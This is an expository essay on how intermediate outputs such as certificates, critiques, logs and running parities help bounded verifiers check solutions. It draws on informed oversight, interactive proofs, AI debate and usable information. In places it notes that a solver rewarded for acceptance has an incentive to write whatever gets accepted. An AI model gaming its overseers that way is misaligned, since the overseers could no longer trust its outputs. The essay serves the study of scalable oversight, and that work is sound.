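# Whether intermediate outputs help a computationally bounded verifier check solutions

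## What is checked, by whom, and within what limits

Verification is the task of deciding whether a proposed solution to a problem is correct. The solver is the person or model that proposes the solution, and the verifier is the person, program or model that accepts or rejects it. In work on interactive proofs, where a weak checker questions a powerful machine, the solver is called the prover. A verifier usually cannot redo the solver's work, so it often looks at something besides the solution, such as a set of test cases, a reviewer's objection or the solver's working. Any such material that reaches the verifier is an intermediate output. Whether it helps depends on what the verifier could have worked out alone. A bounded verifier has limited time, memory, reading capacity or skill, so it may work out far less than the problem and the solution imply.

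X is the problem, Y is the solution, and Z is the intermediate output. C is the correctness of Y, which is 1 if Y solves X and 0 if not. X and Y together determine C, even when nobody can compute it. The verifier never sees C. It sees X and Y, or as much of them as it can process, and may also see Z. It then returns a verdict that should equal C.

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) uses one such case as a running example. A language model draws up a conference schedule and claims that it has no conflicts. X is the list of sessions with the availability of speakers and rooms, Y is the schedule, and C is 1 if every requirement holds. The organiser asks whether a speaker named Lee can attend both a keynote and a panel, and the model answers by pointing to the two entries, which is a Z. If the panel starts at 10:15 and the keynote ends at 10:30, the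 organiser can reject the schedule just by comparing those two times.

### Informed oversight and the partial Sudoku

In AI safety, the question goes back to the informed oversight problem, which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano posed for systems that learn from an overseer's rewards. *Informed oversight*, by the forum user jessicat (2016), gives a compact version in which a strong agent B oversees a weak agent A. A produces an action y, and B gives it a reward B(y). The rewards are meant to make A do its best by B's measure of value, U. This works as long as A cannot improve on B's estimate of y's value. B's greater ability does not guarantee that, because A may work out things while producing y that B never does.

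Suppose A solves a Sudoku puzzle that has many solutions, and outputs only part of its solution. The partial grid has high value if it is consistent with some full solution. B, the overseer, is a better solver than A and can find solutions of its own, but most of them disagree with A's partial grid. This does not show that A is wrong, because both A's grid and B's solution may be valid. So B cannot tell whether the partial grid can be completed. If the puzzle had only one solution, as newspaper Sudokus do, B could solve it and compare.

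Now let A hand over the completed grid as Z. B checks that Z keeps the puzzle's printed digits, that it agrees with Y in every cell that Y fills, and that each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes contains the digits 1 to 9 once. The last check covers 27 groups of nine cells, so B reads 243 entries and does no searching. If every check passes, Z is a completion of Y. B doesn't need to trust A or know how A found the grid, because no grid can pass if Y has no completion. Computer scientists call such a Z a certificate, meaning evidence that settles a claim through a check that takes less work than solving the problem. If a check fails, A has not shown that a completion exists, but one still might, since A may have miscopied a correct grid.

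This remedy does not work for every claim. Another of jessicat's cases uses a one-way function, which is easy to compute and hard to invert. If the valuable strings are those that the function yields from some input beginning with 111, B cannot recognise one by looking at it, but A can reveal the input and B can run the function once to check. If the values are reversed, so that the good strings are those that no short input of that form yields, A has nothing comparable to show. The same problem arises if the good outputs are cat pictures without hidden messages. According to a comment on *Informed oversight*, Arbital's copy of the same text, a short proof in these reversed cases can establish that an output is bad but not that it is good. A useful Z may therefore exist for only one of the two verdicts.

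### Who writes the intermediate output

In the Sudoku case the solver writes Z. This often takes the least extra work, since the solver had to produce the material anyway, but it also creates the clearest conflict of interest. A solver that is rewarded when the verifier accepts its solution has an incentive to write whatever gets it accepted, so the verifier needs a check that doesn't depend on the solver's honesty.

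Z may instead come from a third party, such as a tester who writes test cases from X before seeing Y, or a rival model that looks for faults in Y. A third party can also make mistakes, and it may well make the same ones as the solver if both learned from the same material.

Lastly, the verifier can produce Z itself. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on checking the written reasoning of language models, defines verification as a decision made from that reasoning "and possibly further computation". One method it discusses, self-verification, derives a test from the candidate solution and then has a model generate the verdict. The verifier doesn't have to trust anyone else to produce Z honestly, but it has to use some of its own limited computation.

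Who the author is matters less than what information the author had. A critic who sees only X and Y can only arrange what they already imply, while an examiner with an answer key adds outside information. The data processing inequality, the theorem that computing on data cannot increase the information it carries about something else, therefore limits the critic but not the examiner.

### Two errors, and two promises

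A verdict can be wrong by accepting a wrong solution (false acceptance) or rejecting a correct one (false rejection). Both errors are common in the training of language models. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) reports that rule-based checkers reject answers equivalent to the expected one, such as "0.5" when the expected answer is "1/2", and that superficial cues can sway models acting as judges. The survey also treats "correct", in a training set, as relative to a particular version of a particular checker. That describes the practice fairly, but by that definition the checker could never be wrong, so C and the verdict must be kept separate.

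A checking procedure must meet two conditions. Completeness means that correct solutions can be shown to be correct, and soundness means that wrong ones cannot be made to pass, except with small probability. Both are needed because a verifier could satisfy the first by accepting everything or the second by rejecting everything. *State of the Art Report* (Woodcock, Andersen and colleagues, 2022), a survey of verified computation, first gives the strict form, in which some proof makes the verifier accept each true claim and no proof makes it accept a false one. The Sudoku check meets both conditions. Interactive proofs relax them, requiring the verifier to accept a true claim with probability at least 2/3 and a false one with probability at most 1/3. Repeating the protocol and taking the majority result reduces both error probabilities.

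These promises differ from low error rates on a test set. Soundness must hold for each false claim separately, against every strategy of a dishonest prover, whereas an error rate averages over whatever cases someone collected. Completeness promises only that a convincing Z exists, so the verifier will still reject a solver that is right but fails to supply one. Neither promise makes the solver good at solving problems. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) calls a prover checkable if some verifier always accepts its answer when it is right and never accepts an adversarial proof of a wrong answer. Such a prover may fail on many problems, but it cannot convince that verifier that its wrong answers are right.

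The schedule shows how the promises can be at odds. Suppose it has J requirements and the organiser checks one at random. If the schedule has a conflict, the check passes with probability at most 1 − 1/J, whatever the model answers, and n independent checks all pass with probability at most (1 − 1/J)ⁿ. For J = 100 and a single conflict, it takes 299 random checks to bring the chance of false acceptance below 5%. Checking every requirement once would take only 100, so random checks are inefficient when a long list contains a single fault. If the organiser also misreads one comparison in a hundred, always to the schedule's disadvantage, a faultless schedule would pass all 299 checks only about 5% of the time.

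### Kinds of limit

Running time is the most familiar limit. In the delegated computation that Woodcock and colleagues survey, a weak device sends a task to a powerful one and gets back a result with a proof. The powerful device may run for time polynomial in the length of the input, while the weak one has time for little more than reading the input.

The formal verifier in the same survey has separate limits on the length of the proof, the number of coin flips it may use, the number of places in the proof it may read, and its running time. The proof can therefore be long even though the verifier reads only a few places in it. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) isolates the reading limit for a debate between two provers. Its measure, Debate Query Complexity, is the smallest number of bits, from the input and the debate combined, that a verifier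 must inspect to decide correctly. The provers may write as much as they like, and the measure doesn't count what the verifier computes from the bits it has read.

A verifier with little memory has the opposite problem, since it may see everything but can store almost none of it. *Constant-Coin Complete-Information Debates for P with Arbitrarily Small Strong Error* (2026) describes a verifier that follows the run of a machine with 2k reading heads while storing only the machine's current state and moving a single head of its own. The verifier first secretly picks one of the 2k heads at random. At every step, the prover reports the symbols under all 2k heads, and the verifier checks the report for its chosen head against the input. Because it misses lies about the other heads, it plays m rounds with a fresh secret choice in each, and a dishonest prover has to get a lie past it in every round.

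Skill has no counterpart in the classical theory, where the verifier is an algorithm that carries out every check exactly. People do not. Zhang and colleagues put a lower bound c on the chance that a person executes a check correctly, and model it as

c = f(e, ξ) · exp(−ℓ / r(ξ)),

where e is the effort spent on the check, ξ the person's expertise and tools, and ℓ the cognitive load, meaning how much the person must read and keep in mind. The factor f does not fall as effort or expertise grows, and r does not fall as expertise grows. Fatigue enters as a cap on the number of rounds.

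Zhang and colleagues work through the checking of a matrix product, with targets of at most 5% false acceptance and 10% false rejection. Multiplying the matrices again is an exact check, but under their figures the person does it correctly with probability only 0.938, so the bound on false acceptance is 6.2%, which misses the target. They also consider five smaller randomised checks that together take the same effort. If the person makes no mistakes, a wrong product passes each of these at most half the time. The five checks lower the bound on false acceptance to 3.3% and accept a correct product at least 91.1% of the time, which meets both targets. However, the loads assigned to the checks are assumptions, and no human took part. When the load of the single exact check is halved from 0.20 to 0.10, it meets both targets too. The example therefore supports only the more modest conclusion that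 an exact check is no more reliable than the verifier's ability to carry it out.

### Entropy and mutual information

Shannon entropy measures how uncertain a quantity is, in bits. For outcomes with probabilities p, it is H = −Σ p log₂ p. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, because a guess of heads is usually right, and a two-headed coin has 0. The mutual information I(C;Z) = H(C) − H(C|Z) is the amount by which knowing Z reduces the uncertainty about C, where H(C|Z) is the average uncertainty about C that remains once Z is known. If C is the result of a fair coin flip, the mutual information is 1 bit when Z always reports C correctly, 0 when Z is the result of an unrelated flip, and 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits when Z reports C correctly nine times in ten.

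*Odds Law* (2026) applies the measure to checking. It treats correctness as a hidden bit and a verifier as a noisy channel from that bit to a verdict. The mutual information between correctness and all the available evidence limits how reliable the verifier can be. This limit does not depend on how much computation the evidence requires, so evidence that shows the answer immediately can score the same as evidence that takes a century of computing. Usable information, a notion introduced after mutual information, counts only what a predictor of a given kind can extract.

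### Sixteen bits and a claimed parity

In a small example, X is a string of 16 random bits, each set by a fair coin flip. The parity of a string is 1 if it contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. The solver announces a bit Y as the parity of X, and Y is right exactly half the time, whatever the string is. So C is a fair coin flip, with an entropy of 1 bit.

The solver can also supply a Z of 16 bits, the running parities. The kth is the parity of the first k bits of X, so the sixteenth is the parity of the whole string. For a string that begins 1, 0, 1, 1, the running parities begin 1, 1, 0, 1. Each parity after the first can be computed from the one before it and one new bit of X. It stays the same if the new bit is 0 and flips if the new bit is 1.

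The verifier knows all these rules and can calculate without limit, but it may read only 8 symbols in total from X, Y and Z. Checking the claim directly would require reading 17 symbols, the whole string and the announced bit. Providing Z increases the number of available symbols to 33, but the verifier cannot assume that the 16 new ones are the true running parities, because the solver could have written any 16 bits.

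## The information limit on intermediate outputs

Suppose the verifier in the parity example may read all 33 symbols. It reads the 16 bits of X and the announced bit Y, works out the parity and knows C for certain. The running parities add nothing, even if the solver reported them honestly, because the verifier can compute the same 16 symbols itself. More generally, a verifier that knows the problem X and the solution Y and has unlimited computation learns nothing more about C from any intermediate output Z computed from X and Y.

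### The theorem and its proof

Let Z = g(X, Y, R), where g is a fixed procedure and R is a source of randomness, such as coin flips, that is independent of X, Y and C. The limit is the equation

I(C; X, Y, Z) = I(C; X, Y).

To prove it, split the left side with the chain rule for mutual information:

I(C; X, Y, Z) = I(C; X, Y) + I(C; Z | X, Y).

The last term is the average amount by which Z reduces the uncertainty about C for someone who already knows X and Y. For a given problem and solution, Z depends only on R, which is independent of C, so the term is zero. Z alone cannot carry more information about C than X, Y and Z together, so I(C; Z) ≤ I(C; X, Y). This is the data processing inequality.

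The limit also applies to verdicts. Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026) prove in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* that adding such a Z to the evidence leaves the probability of each possible answer unchanged. A verifier minimizes its errors by accepting when the probability that C is 1 is above one half and rejecting when it is below. Since Z doesn't change that probability, the lowest achievable error is the same with or without Z.

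*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) reaches the same kind of result by simulating Z. Suppose some rule takes X, Y and Z and gives the wrong verdict 3% of the time. A verifier without Z can run g on X and Y with its own random bits and give the rule that output in place of Z. The simulated Z has the same statistical relation to X, Y and C as the original, so the verifier also errs 3% of the time. The theorem ignores how long g takes to run, which may be a month.

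A stronger result holds for mathematics and fully specified code. X and Y already determine C, so H(C|X,Y) = 0 and Z has no uncertainty left to remove. This is true even when no algorithm can settle the question in general. For example, a program's text determines whether it halts on every input, but Turing's work implies that no algorithm can decide this for all programs. The unbounded verifier of information theory is therefore more powerful than any machine. Given a partial Sudoku, it already knows whether a completion exists, so the completed grid that was useful to overseer B gives it zero bits of information.

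### Where something is left to learn

There is also a bound for every Z, whatever its origin:

I(C; Z | X, Y) = H(C|X,Y) − H(C|X,Y,Z) ≤ H(C|X,Y).

An intermediate output Z cannot remove more uncertainty about C than X and Y leave. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) cites a similar bound by Yang and colleagues, in which a transcript can provide no more information about the answer than the uncertainty that remains given the question. Because C has only two values, the lowest achievable error rate without Z is at most half of H(C|X,Y), so no Z can reduce the error rate by more than that. If X and Y leave 0.1 bits of uncertainty, even a perfect Z can lower the error rate by at most 5 percentage points.

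This qualifies the earlier contrast between a critic and an examiner with an answer key. For an arithmetic question, even the key gives an unbounded verifier no new information. Outside information helps such a verifier only when X and Y do not determine C, which commonly happens in three ways.

Z may contain a new observation. Ao and colleagues wrote four-option multiple-choice questions about 200 fictional entities and put the answers in a lookup tool. A language model answered 24.3% correctly without the tool, about the same as guessing, and 82.7% with it. They also tested the model on 200 questions from MMLU, a benchmark of general knowledge, with a Wikipedia search tool that mostly repeated what the model already knew. It answered 90.7% correctly alone and 87.2% with the search tool. When correctness depends on facts that X omits, a critic who has memorised an encyclopaedia can supply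 new information as the lookup tool did.

Ao and colleagues count the results of running a program as new signals, but a result adds new information only if it depends on something that X leaves out, such as the behaviour of a remote server. If X completely specifies the language, libraries and inputs, a test result follows from X and Y, and an unbounded verifier could predict it. Both kinds of result are equally surprising to a programmer who cannot run the code in their head.

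The specification may also omit something the user wanted. Suppose a user asks for a program that sorts a list of names, and the program puts all capital letters before small ones, so that "Zoe" comes before "adam". If half of the users who write such a request want this order and half don't, X and Y leave one bit of uncertainty about whether the program does what the user wanted. A test case from the user that shows the desired order of both names removes this uncertainty, but one that a language model writes from the same request removes none of it, because the model has to guess which order the user meant.

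Finally, Z can reveal something about how the solver arrived at Y. For example, suppose a gauge shows a digit from 0 to 9, each equally likely. A solver reports the digit, but half the time it doesn't look and picks a digit at random. Its report is correct with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, so C has 0.99 bits of uncertainty. A verifier who sees only the report does best by always accepting it, and is wrong 45% of the time. If Z is a truthful log of whether the solver looked, the verifier can accept when it did and reject when it did not, which reduces the error to 5% and removes 0.76 bits of the uncertainty. The theorem does not apply to this log because the log cannot be computed from the question and the reported digit. In a mathematical problem, the same log would add no information, since a guessed proof is still correct if every step holds.

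### When a summary replaces the source

So far the verifier has received Z in addition to X and Y. Often it receives something in their place, such as an abstract of a long proof or a colleague's account of a code change. Call the replacement M. If someone computes M from X and Y, the chain rule gives the loss exactly:

I(C; X, Y) − I(C; M) = I(C; X, Y | M).

The right side is the information about C that the source would add for a reader who already has the summary. It is never negative, and it has little to do with the summary's length. In the parity example, a copy of X and Y with one bit of X missing carries no information about C, because the missing bit is equally likely to make the parity odd or even. A two-bit summary that gives the true parity and the announced one keeps all the information about C.

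Ao and colleagues derive the same quantity as the loss from communication under the logarithmic score, where a forecaster's penalty is −log of the probability it gave to what happened. Under the Brier score, which uses squared errors, the loss is the average squared difference between the probability a reader of the source would assign and the probability a reader of the summary would assign.

They also measured such losses by passing MMLU questions along a chain of language models in which only the first received the question. The model that scored 90.7% alone scored 41.2% at the end of a chain of two, 43.5% with three and 22.5% with five. These figures exaggerate how much summaries lose in ordinary use. In the chain of three, the first model was instructed to analyse the question in two or three paragraphs without answering it, so its message left out the answer, the most useful thing it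 could have included. Accuracy also depended heavily on the form of the message. On a subset of 50 questions, chains of three scored 58.1% when they passed prose and 75.2% when they passed four probabilities, one per option.

Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?*, use the term "relay information loss" for the corresponding loss between two workers, which is zero if the first worker passes on its full context. In 18 comparisons across five benchmarks and three model sizes, they found that short messages helped when they kept nearly everything the next worker needed, and helped weaker models most. When the messages dropped something necessary, the gain shrank or became a loss, especially for stronger models. An ideal reader could never gain from losing part of the context, so the benefit to weaker models must come from how they use what they read.

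A verifier that starts from a summary may still be able to look things up in the source. Ao and colleagues show that, in this situation, the best summary for an immediate verdict can be a poor guide to further checking. In one of their models, an inspector may send ten bits about a store. Each of ten items is either available or not, and a backup is in one of 1,024 places. Suppose 21 in 22 requests ask about one of the ten items and the rest ask where the backup is. If the inspector reports which items are available, the recipient fails on about 4.5% of requests when it must answer immediately, but finding the backup may take 1,023 checks. If the inspector reports the backup's location instead, immediate answers fail almost 48% of the time, but one check is enough to answer any request with certainty.

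### Available information and its use

The result that other papers cite from Ao and colleagues is in their version of 31 March 2026. It concerns a network of agents, which are language models that each handle one stage of a task and send messages to one another. If no new signals enter along the way, the network cannot outperform a single ideal decision maker who sees all the same evidence. This decision maker computes every probability correctly, however much computation that takes, and, as Anchan and Sen point out, has no limit on its capacity.

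Ao and colleagues call the lowest expected loss that any rule can reach with given evidence the Bayes risk. The expected loss of a real verifier is therefore the sum of two parts:

expected loss = Bayes risk + excess.

The Bayes risk depends on what the evidence contains. The excess risk is the additional risk the verifier incurs by using that evidence badly. A Z computed from X and Y cannot change the Bayes risk but may reduce the excess risk. In mathematics the Bayes risk is zero, so every mistake a verifier makes comes from using the evidence badly.

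The experiments with tools show both parts. The lookup tool reduced the Bayes risk because the answers were not available elsewhere. But if the lookup always returns the right facts, a perfect user of the tool would have answered every question correctly, so the remaining wrong answers (17.3%) are excess. In the Wikipedia experiment, an ideal decision maker could have ignored the search results and done no worse than before, so the fall from 90.7% to 87.2% must also be excess, unless it is due to sampling error.

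Tran and Kiela apply the theorem to the dispute over whether a team of agents reasons better than one agent. They fix the number of thinking tokens, the pieces of text a model may write before it answers, so that a team cannot win merely by writing more. They argue that messages between agents are a processed version of the full context, so a single agent with this context can do at least as well. They assume that the single agent makes perfect use of its context. *PACE* (2026) lists the two conditions behind the argument: an equal token budget, and reasoning that does not deteriorate as the context grows.

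They compared one agent with five kinds of team on questions that require several facts in sequence, using models released in 2025. Averaged over two datasets and four models, the single agent answered 41.8% correctly with 1,000 thinking tokens, and the best kind of team, a debate, answered 38.8%. With 10,000 tokens the scores were almost equal, at 42.6% and 42.3%. With 100 tokens, too few for useful reasoning, the debating team answered 37.0% correctly and the single agent 29.0%.

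Tran and Kiela also tested damaged contexts. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, the single agent stayed ahead of a team that worked in sequence, but at 70% the team was clearly better. The order also reversed under heavy token masking. It did not reverse when they added irrelevant sentences, and the single agent kept a small lead at the heaviest level of deletion. Tran and Kiela had predicted that teams could catch up once the single agent's access to its context became poor enough, and the results support this more for corrupted text than for text that is merely longer.

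The theorem only partly explains these results. Thinking tokens are also an intermediate output, which the agent computes from the question with some randomness, so by the same theorem they add no information about the answer. Yet the single agent's average rose from 29.0% to 41.8% when its budget grew from 100 tokens to 1,000. That gain is a reduction in excess, and it is larger than any gap between the single agent and the best team in these averages. The theorem limits only the available information, so it cannot predict the size of the gain or show which way of organising the work reduces the excess most.

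### Checks that fail together

How much a verifier gains from running several unreliable checks depends on whether the checks make their mistakes independently. *Odds Law* describes a check by two rates: β, the probability that it accepts a correct solution, and α, the probability that it accepts a wrong one. By Bayes' rule, an acceptance multiplies the odds that the solution is correct by β/α. In the paper's example, 55% of solutions are correct (odds of 1.22), and each check has β = 0.8 and α = 0.2. One acceptance multiplies the odds by 4, which raises the probability to 83%. Five acceptances raise it above 99.9% if the checks are independent given whether the solution is correct.

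At the opposite extreme, the second check always repeats the first check's verdict. Once the first check accepts, the second is certain to accept whether or not the solution is correct, so its acceptance multiplies the odds by 1 and the probability stays at 83%. Partial copying falls in between. If the second check repeats the first verdict half of the time and otherwise judges independently, then after a first acceptance it accepts correct solutions with probability 0.9 and wrong ones with probability 0.6. Its acceptance multiplies the odds by only 1.5 and raises the probability to 88%, compared with 95% for two independent checks.

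Shared errors can also limit how much evidence any number of checks can provide. Suppose that 5% of wrong solutions contain a flaw that none of the checkers can see. Every checker will accept these solutions, so unanimous acceptance can multiply the odds of correctness by at most 1/0.05 = 20. If the probability of correctness starts at 55%, it can rise to at most about 96%, even if a thousand such checkers agree.

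*Odds Law* also uses the data processing inequality to derive a ceiling on reliability. A chain of checks that read the same evidence cannot give a more reliable decision than the best decision from that evidence. This is correct, but the paper also calls checks that reread the same signal redundant, which is too strong. When X and Y determine C, the best decision from them is perfect, so the ceiling leaves plenty of room for improvement. The random checks of the conference schedule all read the same schedule, but each new one still reduced the chance of missing the conflict because it tested a newly drawn requirement. If the organiser had checked one requirement 299 times, the later checks could only have caught misreadings of that requirement. The same document can support many independent checks if each can catch errors the others miss.

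Voting works in a similar way. *Odds Law* models voters who share some circumstance S, such as the type of problem, and who err independently once S is known. As the number of voters grows, the probability that the majority is wrong approaches the probability of a circumstance in which each voter is right less than half the time. Suppose each voter is right 90% of the time on ordinary problems but only 30% of the time on a difficult type that makes up one problem in twenty. A single voter is wrong on 13% of problems. A very large committee is wrong on about 5%, because it fails on nearly every problem of the difficult type. Adding voters cannot reduce this. If the voters were right 60% of the time on that type, a large enough committee would get almost every problem right.

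The paper condenses this dependence into an effective number of voters,

n / (1 + (n − 1)γ),

where n is the actual number and γ the correlation between any two votes. In the committee with the 30% weakness, γ is about 0.15, so even an enormous committee counts as no more than 6.6 independent voters. This number describes how much the share of correct votes varies from problem to problem, and it can mislead about accuracy. Seven voters who were each right 87% of the time and truly independent would produce a wrong majority on only 0.7% of problems, about a seventh of the large committee's error.

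## Information that a bounded verifier can use

Mutual information is the same for a coded letter and its plain text, because an unbounded reader can break the code. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) proposed predictive V-information, which distinguishes the two. Later papers often call it usable information. It measures how much a piece of evidence improves the best prediction someone can make using only certain rules.

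### Predictive families and V-entropy

These rules make up the predictive family, V. Each rule f takes evidence W and returns a probability for every possible value of the unknown quantity, here the solution's correctness, C. It must also return probabilities when it receives no evidence. The choice of V expresses the verifier's limits. For example, V may contain every rule that runs within a minute, every rule that reads at most 8 symbols, or every function that a particular neural network can compute for some setting of its weights.

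The logarithmic score sets each rule's penalty, here in bits: 0.15 if the rule gave the true value a probability of 0.9, 1 if it gave 0.5 and 3.3 if it gave 0.1. V-entropy is the lowest average penalty that the rules in V can reach or approach:

H_V(C|W) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[W](C).

H_V(C) is the same quantity without any evidence, and the usable information is the difference:

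I_V(W→C) = H_V(C) − H_V(C|W).

Xu and colleagues write X for the evidence and Y for the unknown quantity, so their version reads I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

For any rule, the average penalty equals the Shannon entropy H(C|W) plus an excess that is zero only if the rule always returns the true probabilities. If V contains every function, one of its rules does so, and V-information equals mutual information. If V is smaller, the excess may be above zero for every rule in V. V-entropy is therefore H(C|W), which is the Bayes risk under the logarithmic score, plus the lowest excess of any rule in V. In mathematics, the Bayes risk is zero, so V-entropy equals that lowest excess.

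A verifier's limited skill can leave it unable to use information in its inputs. For example, let a and b be two fair coin flips, written as 0 or 1, and let C be 1 if they differ and 0 otherwise. Suppose V contains only rules that multiply each input by a weight, add the results and turn the sum into a probability. No such rule predicts C better than always answering 1/2, so a and b carry 0 bits of usable information about C, although their mutual information with C is 1 bit. Now add the product ab as a third input. The sum a + b − 2ab equals C in all four cases, so rules in V can now predict C with arbitrarily high confidence. A verifier that could multiply a and b itself would gain nothing from being given the product.

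*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) finds the same dependence in comparisons of neural networks' internal representations. Two representations that look different to a restricted observer may look identical to a more capable one.

### How computation creates usable information

Xu and colleagues illustrate the measure with RSA, an encryption scheme in which anyone can encrypt a message with a public key but only the holder of a private key can easily decrypt it. Let W be an encrypted message, t the decryption procedure and L a label such as the message's topic. An unbounded reader can work out the private key from the public one, so W and t(W) have the same mutual information with L. For a family V of ordinary language-processing rules, however,

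I_V(t(W)→L) > I_V(W→L) ≈ 0.

Decrypting a message raises the information a bounded verifier can use from almost nothing to whatever the plain text offers. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) gives a similar example from physics, where running a simulation makes implicit structure usable to a bounded observer.

Xu and colleagues say that processing can increase V-information, which they describe as a violation of the data processing inequality. Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024), in *Data Checklist*, say that there is no violation, because processing only makes existing information more usable. The disagreement is about wording, since the inequality is a theorem about Shannon information and does not hold for V-information.

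V-information also depends on direction, unlike mutual information. If h is a one-way function and V contains every rule that runs in polynomial time, an input u helps greatly in predicting h(u), but h(u) barely helps in predicting u. This is why revealing the input that begins with 111 helps the overseer in the informed oversight problem.

### The gain from an intermediate output

A verifier that already has the problem and the solution needs to know what Z adds to them. The gain is

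I_V(Z→C|X,Y) = H_V(C|X,Y) − H_V(C|X,Y,Z).

*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) introduced this conditional form to study what the layers of a language model represent. If V contains every function and Z is computed from X and Y, the gain is zero.

In the parity example, V contains every rule that reads at most 8 symbols, with no limit on how it chooses them or how much it computes afterwards. Without Z, such a rule leaves at least 8 of the 16 bits of X unread. The unread bits are equally likely to have odd or even parity, so the claim is right with probability 1/2 whatever the rule has read. The best rule outputs a probability of 1/2 and has a log loss of 1 bit, and its verdicts are right 50% of the time. So H_V(C|X,Y) is 1 bit, and X and Y provide 0 bits of usable information.

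Suppose the solver reports the running parities honestly. The last one is the parity of X, so the verifier can compare it with the announced bit, accepting if they match and rejecting if they differ. This rule uses two of the verifier's eight symbols and is always right, so H_V(C|X,Y,Z) is 0 and the gain is 1 bit. The Shannon information about C is 1 bit with or without Z.

The gain depends on how many symbols the verifier may read. A verifier that may read only one symbol gains nothing, because it needs both the last running parity and the claim. With a limit of 2 to 16 symbols, it gains the full bit. With a limit of 17 or more, it can compute the parity itself, so it again gains nothing. An intermediate output is therefore most useful to a verifier that can't check the claim without it but can read enough symbols to use it.

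The last running parity also shows why Z must be measured together with X and Y. On its own, it carries no information about C, because the claim is right half the time whether the parity is odd or even. X and Y without Z also contain 0 bits of usable information, so comparing the two separate measurements would wrongly suggest that Z doesn't help.

Hewitt and colleagues encountered a milder version of this mistake when studying RoBERTa, a 2019 language model. They trained linear classifiers to predict each word's part of speech from the model's activations. Classifiers that saw only layer 2 had 0.119 bits of uncertainty left, and those that saw only layer 12 had 0.161 bits, so the later layer seemed to have lost information. When the classifiers also received the model's input layer, which identifies the word, the uncertainty was 0.115 bits with layer 2 and 0.116 bits with layer 12. Almost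 all the information layer 12 had lost was available from the word itself. For the same reason, a critique that doesn't repeat the solution may score badly on its own but still give a reader who has the solution everything they need.

### Optional ignorance

An extra input cannot raise the V-entropy if V satisfies a condition that Xu and colleagues call optional ignorance. This condition requires that, for any probabilities a rule in V can return, V also contains a rule that returns them whatever input it receives. Hewitt and colleagues extend the condition to several inputs. If V contains a rule that works with Z fixed at some constant, it must also contain one that gives the same answers whatever the value of Z.

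The gain is never negative. The best rule for a verifier without Z operates with Z fixed at a constant. By optional ignorance, V also contains a rule that gives those same answers whatever the value of Z. The best rule with access to Z does at least as well as this one, so H_V(C|X,Y,Z) ≤ H_V(C|X,Y).

A neural network satisfies the condition if all its weights are trainable, because training can set the weights on Z to zero. Hewitt and colleagues point out that a network whose first layer is random and frozen may not, because that layer mixes the inputs before they reach the rest of the network. In a minimal example, the frozen layer adds two numbers, the first of which is +1 for a correct solution and −1 for a wrong one. If the second is always 0, the sum determines C and the V-entropy is 0. If a coin flip sets the second to +1 or −1, the sum is +2 or −2 half the time and still determines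 C. The other half of the time, the sum is 0 and gives no information about C. The V-entropy rises to 0.5 bits, so the extra input has a gain of −0.5 bits.

Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, assume that human learners satisfy optional ignorance, meaning that they can disregard information that does not help them. This is plausible for people who have learned what to disregard by practising with feedback. It is less plausible for a reviewer who has just read a fluent but mistaken argument, or who has spent most of the available time on the commentary instead of the solution.

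Even when V satisfies the condition, the result concerns the best rules in V, and the best rule with Z may differ from the best rule without it. An actual verifier, whether a trained model or a hired person, applies a single rule, perhaps learned from material without any Z, so it may not handle Z well. This may be why the model that answered general-knowledge questions did worse with its Wikipedia search tool than without it.

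### Gains and losses in single cases

The best rule in V can still be misled in particular cases. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, define pointwise V-information, the usable information in a single case. For an intermediate output z, its conditional form is

−log₂ g[x,y](c) + log₂ g′[x,y,z](c),

where g is the best rule without Z, g′ is the best rule with Z, and c is the true correctness. The average of this quantity over all cases is the gain, which optional ignorance keeps at zero or above. Individual values can be negative.

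Suppose the honest solver in the parity example gets its last running parity right nine times in ten, independently of the claim. The verifier compares this symbol with the claim and gives the indicated verdict a probability of 0.9. When the symbol is right, the verifier's probability for the correct verdict rises from 0.5 to 0.9, a gain of 0.85 bits. When the symbol is wrong, that probability falls from 0.5 to 0.1, a loss of 2.32 bits. The average gain is 0.53 bits, so the verifier is right to use the symbol. But in one case in ten, the verifier will hold a wrong verdict with 90% confidence.

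Negative values may also mean that the labels are wrong. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained the language model BERT to judge whether sentences were grammatical. "Cynthia chewed." had a value of −3.5 bits because the dataset labeled it ungrammatical, though the verb needs no object and the sentence may well be fine. Anyone measuring the gain from critiques this way should therefore recheck the labels of the lowest-value cases before concluding that the critiques are at fault. A positive value doesn't guarantee a correct verdict either. In the three datasets they examined, BERT's predictions started to go wrong when the value fell to about 0.5 bits.

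Two methods use conditional measures of this kind to score written reasoning. *REV* (2022) scores a rationale for an answer by the information it adds beyond a vacuous one, such as a rationale that merely restates the answer. *ReCEval* (2023) uses pointwise V-information to score how informative the steps of a reasoning chain are. Both scores depend on which quantity the rules must predict. A verifier needs the gain in predicting C. If the rules predict the solver's answer instead, a persuasive argument for a wrong answer scores well because it makes that answer easy to predict.

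### Estimating the gain

To estimate the gain, a researcher collects cases whose correctness is known and trains two copies of the same model to predict whether each case is correct. One copy gets X and Y with a blank in place of Z, and the other gets all three. The estimate is the difference between their average penalties on cases held back from training.

Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the error of such estimates. Let N be the number of cases, and suppose that the logarithm of every probability a rule gives lies between −B and B. Then, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the measured V-information differs from the true value by at most

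4R + 2B √(2 ln(1/δ) / N).

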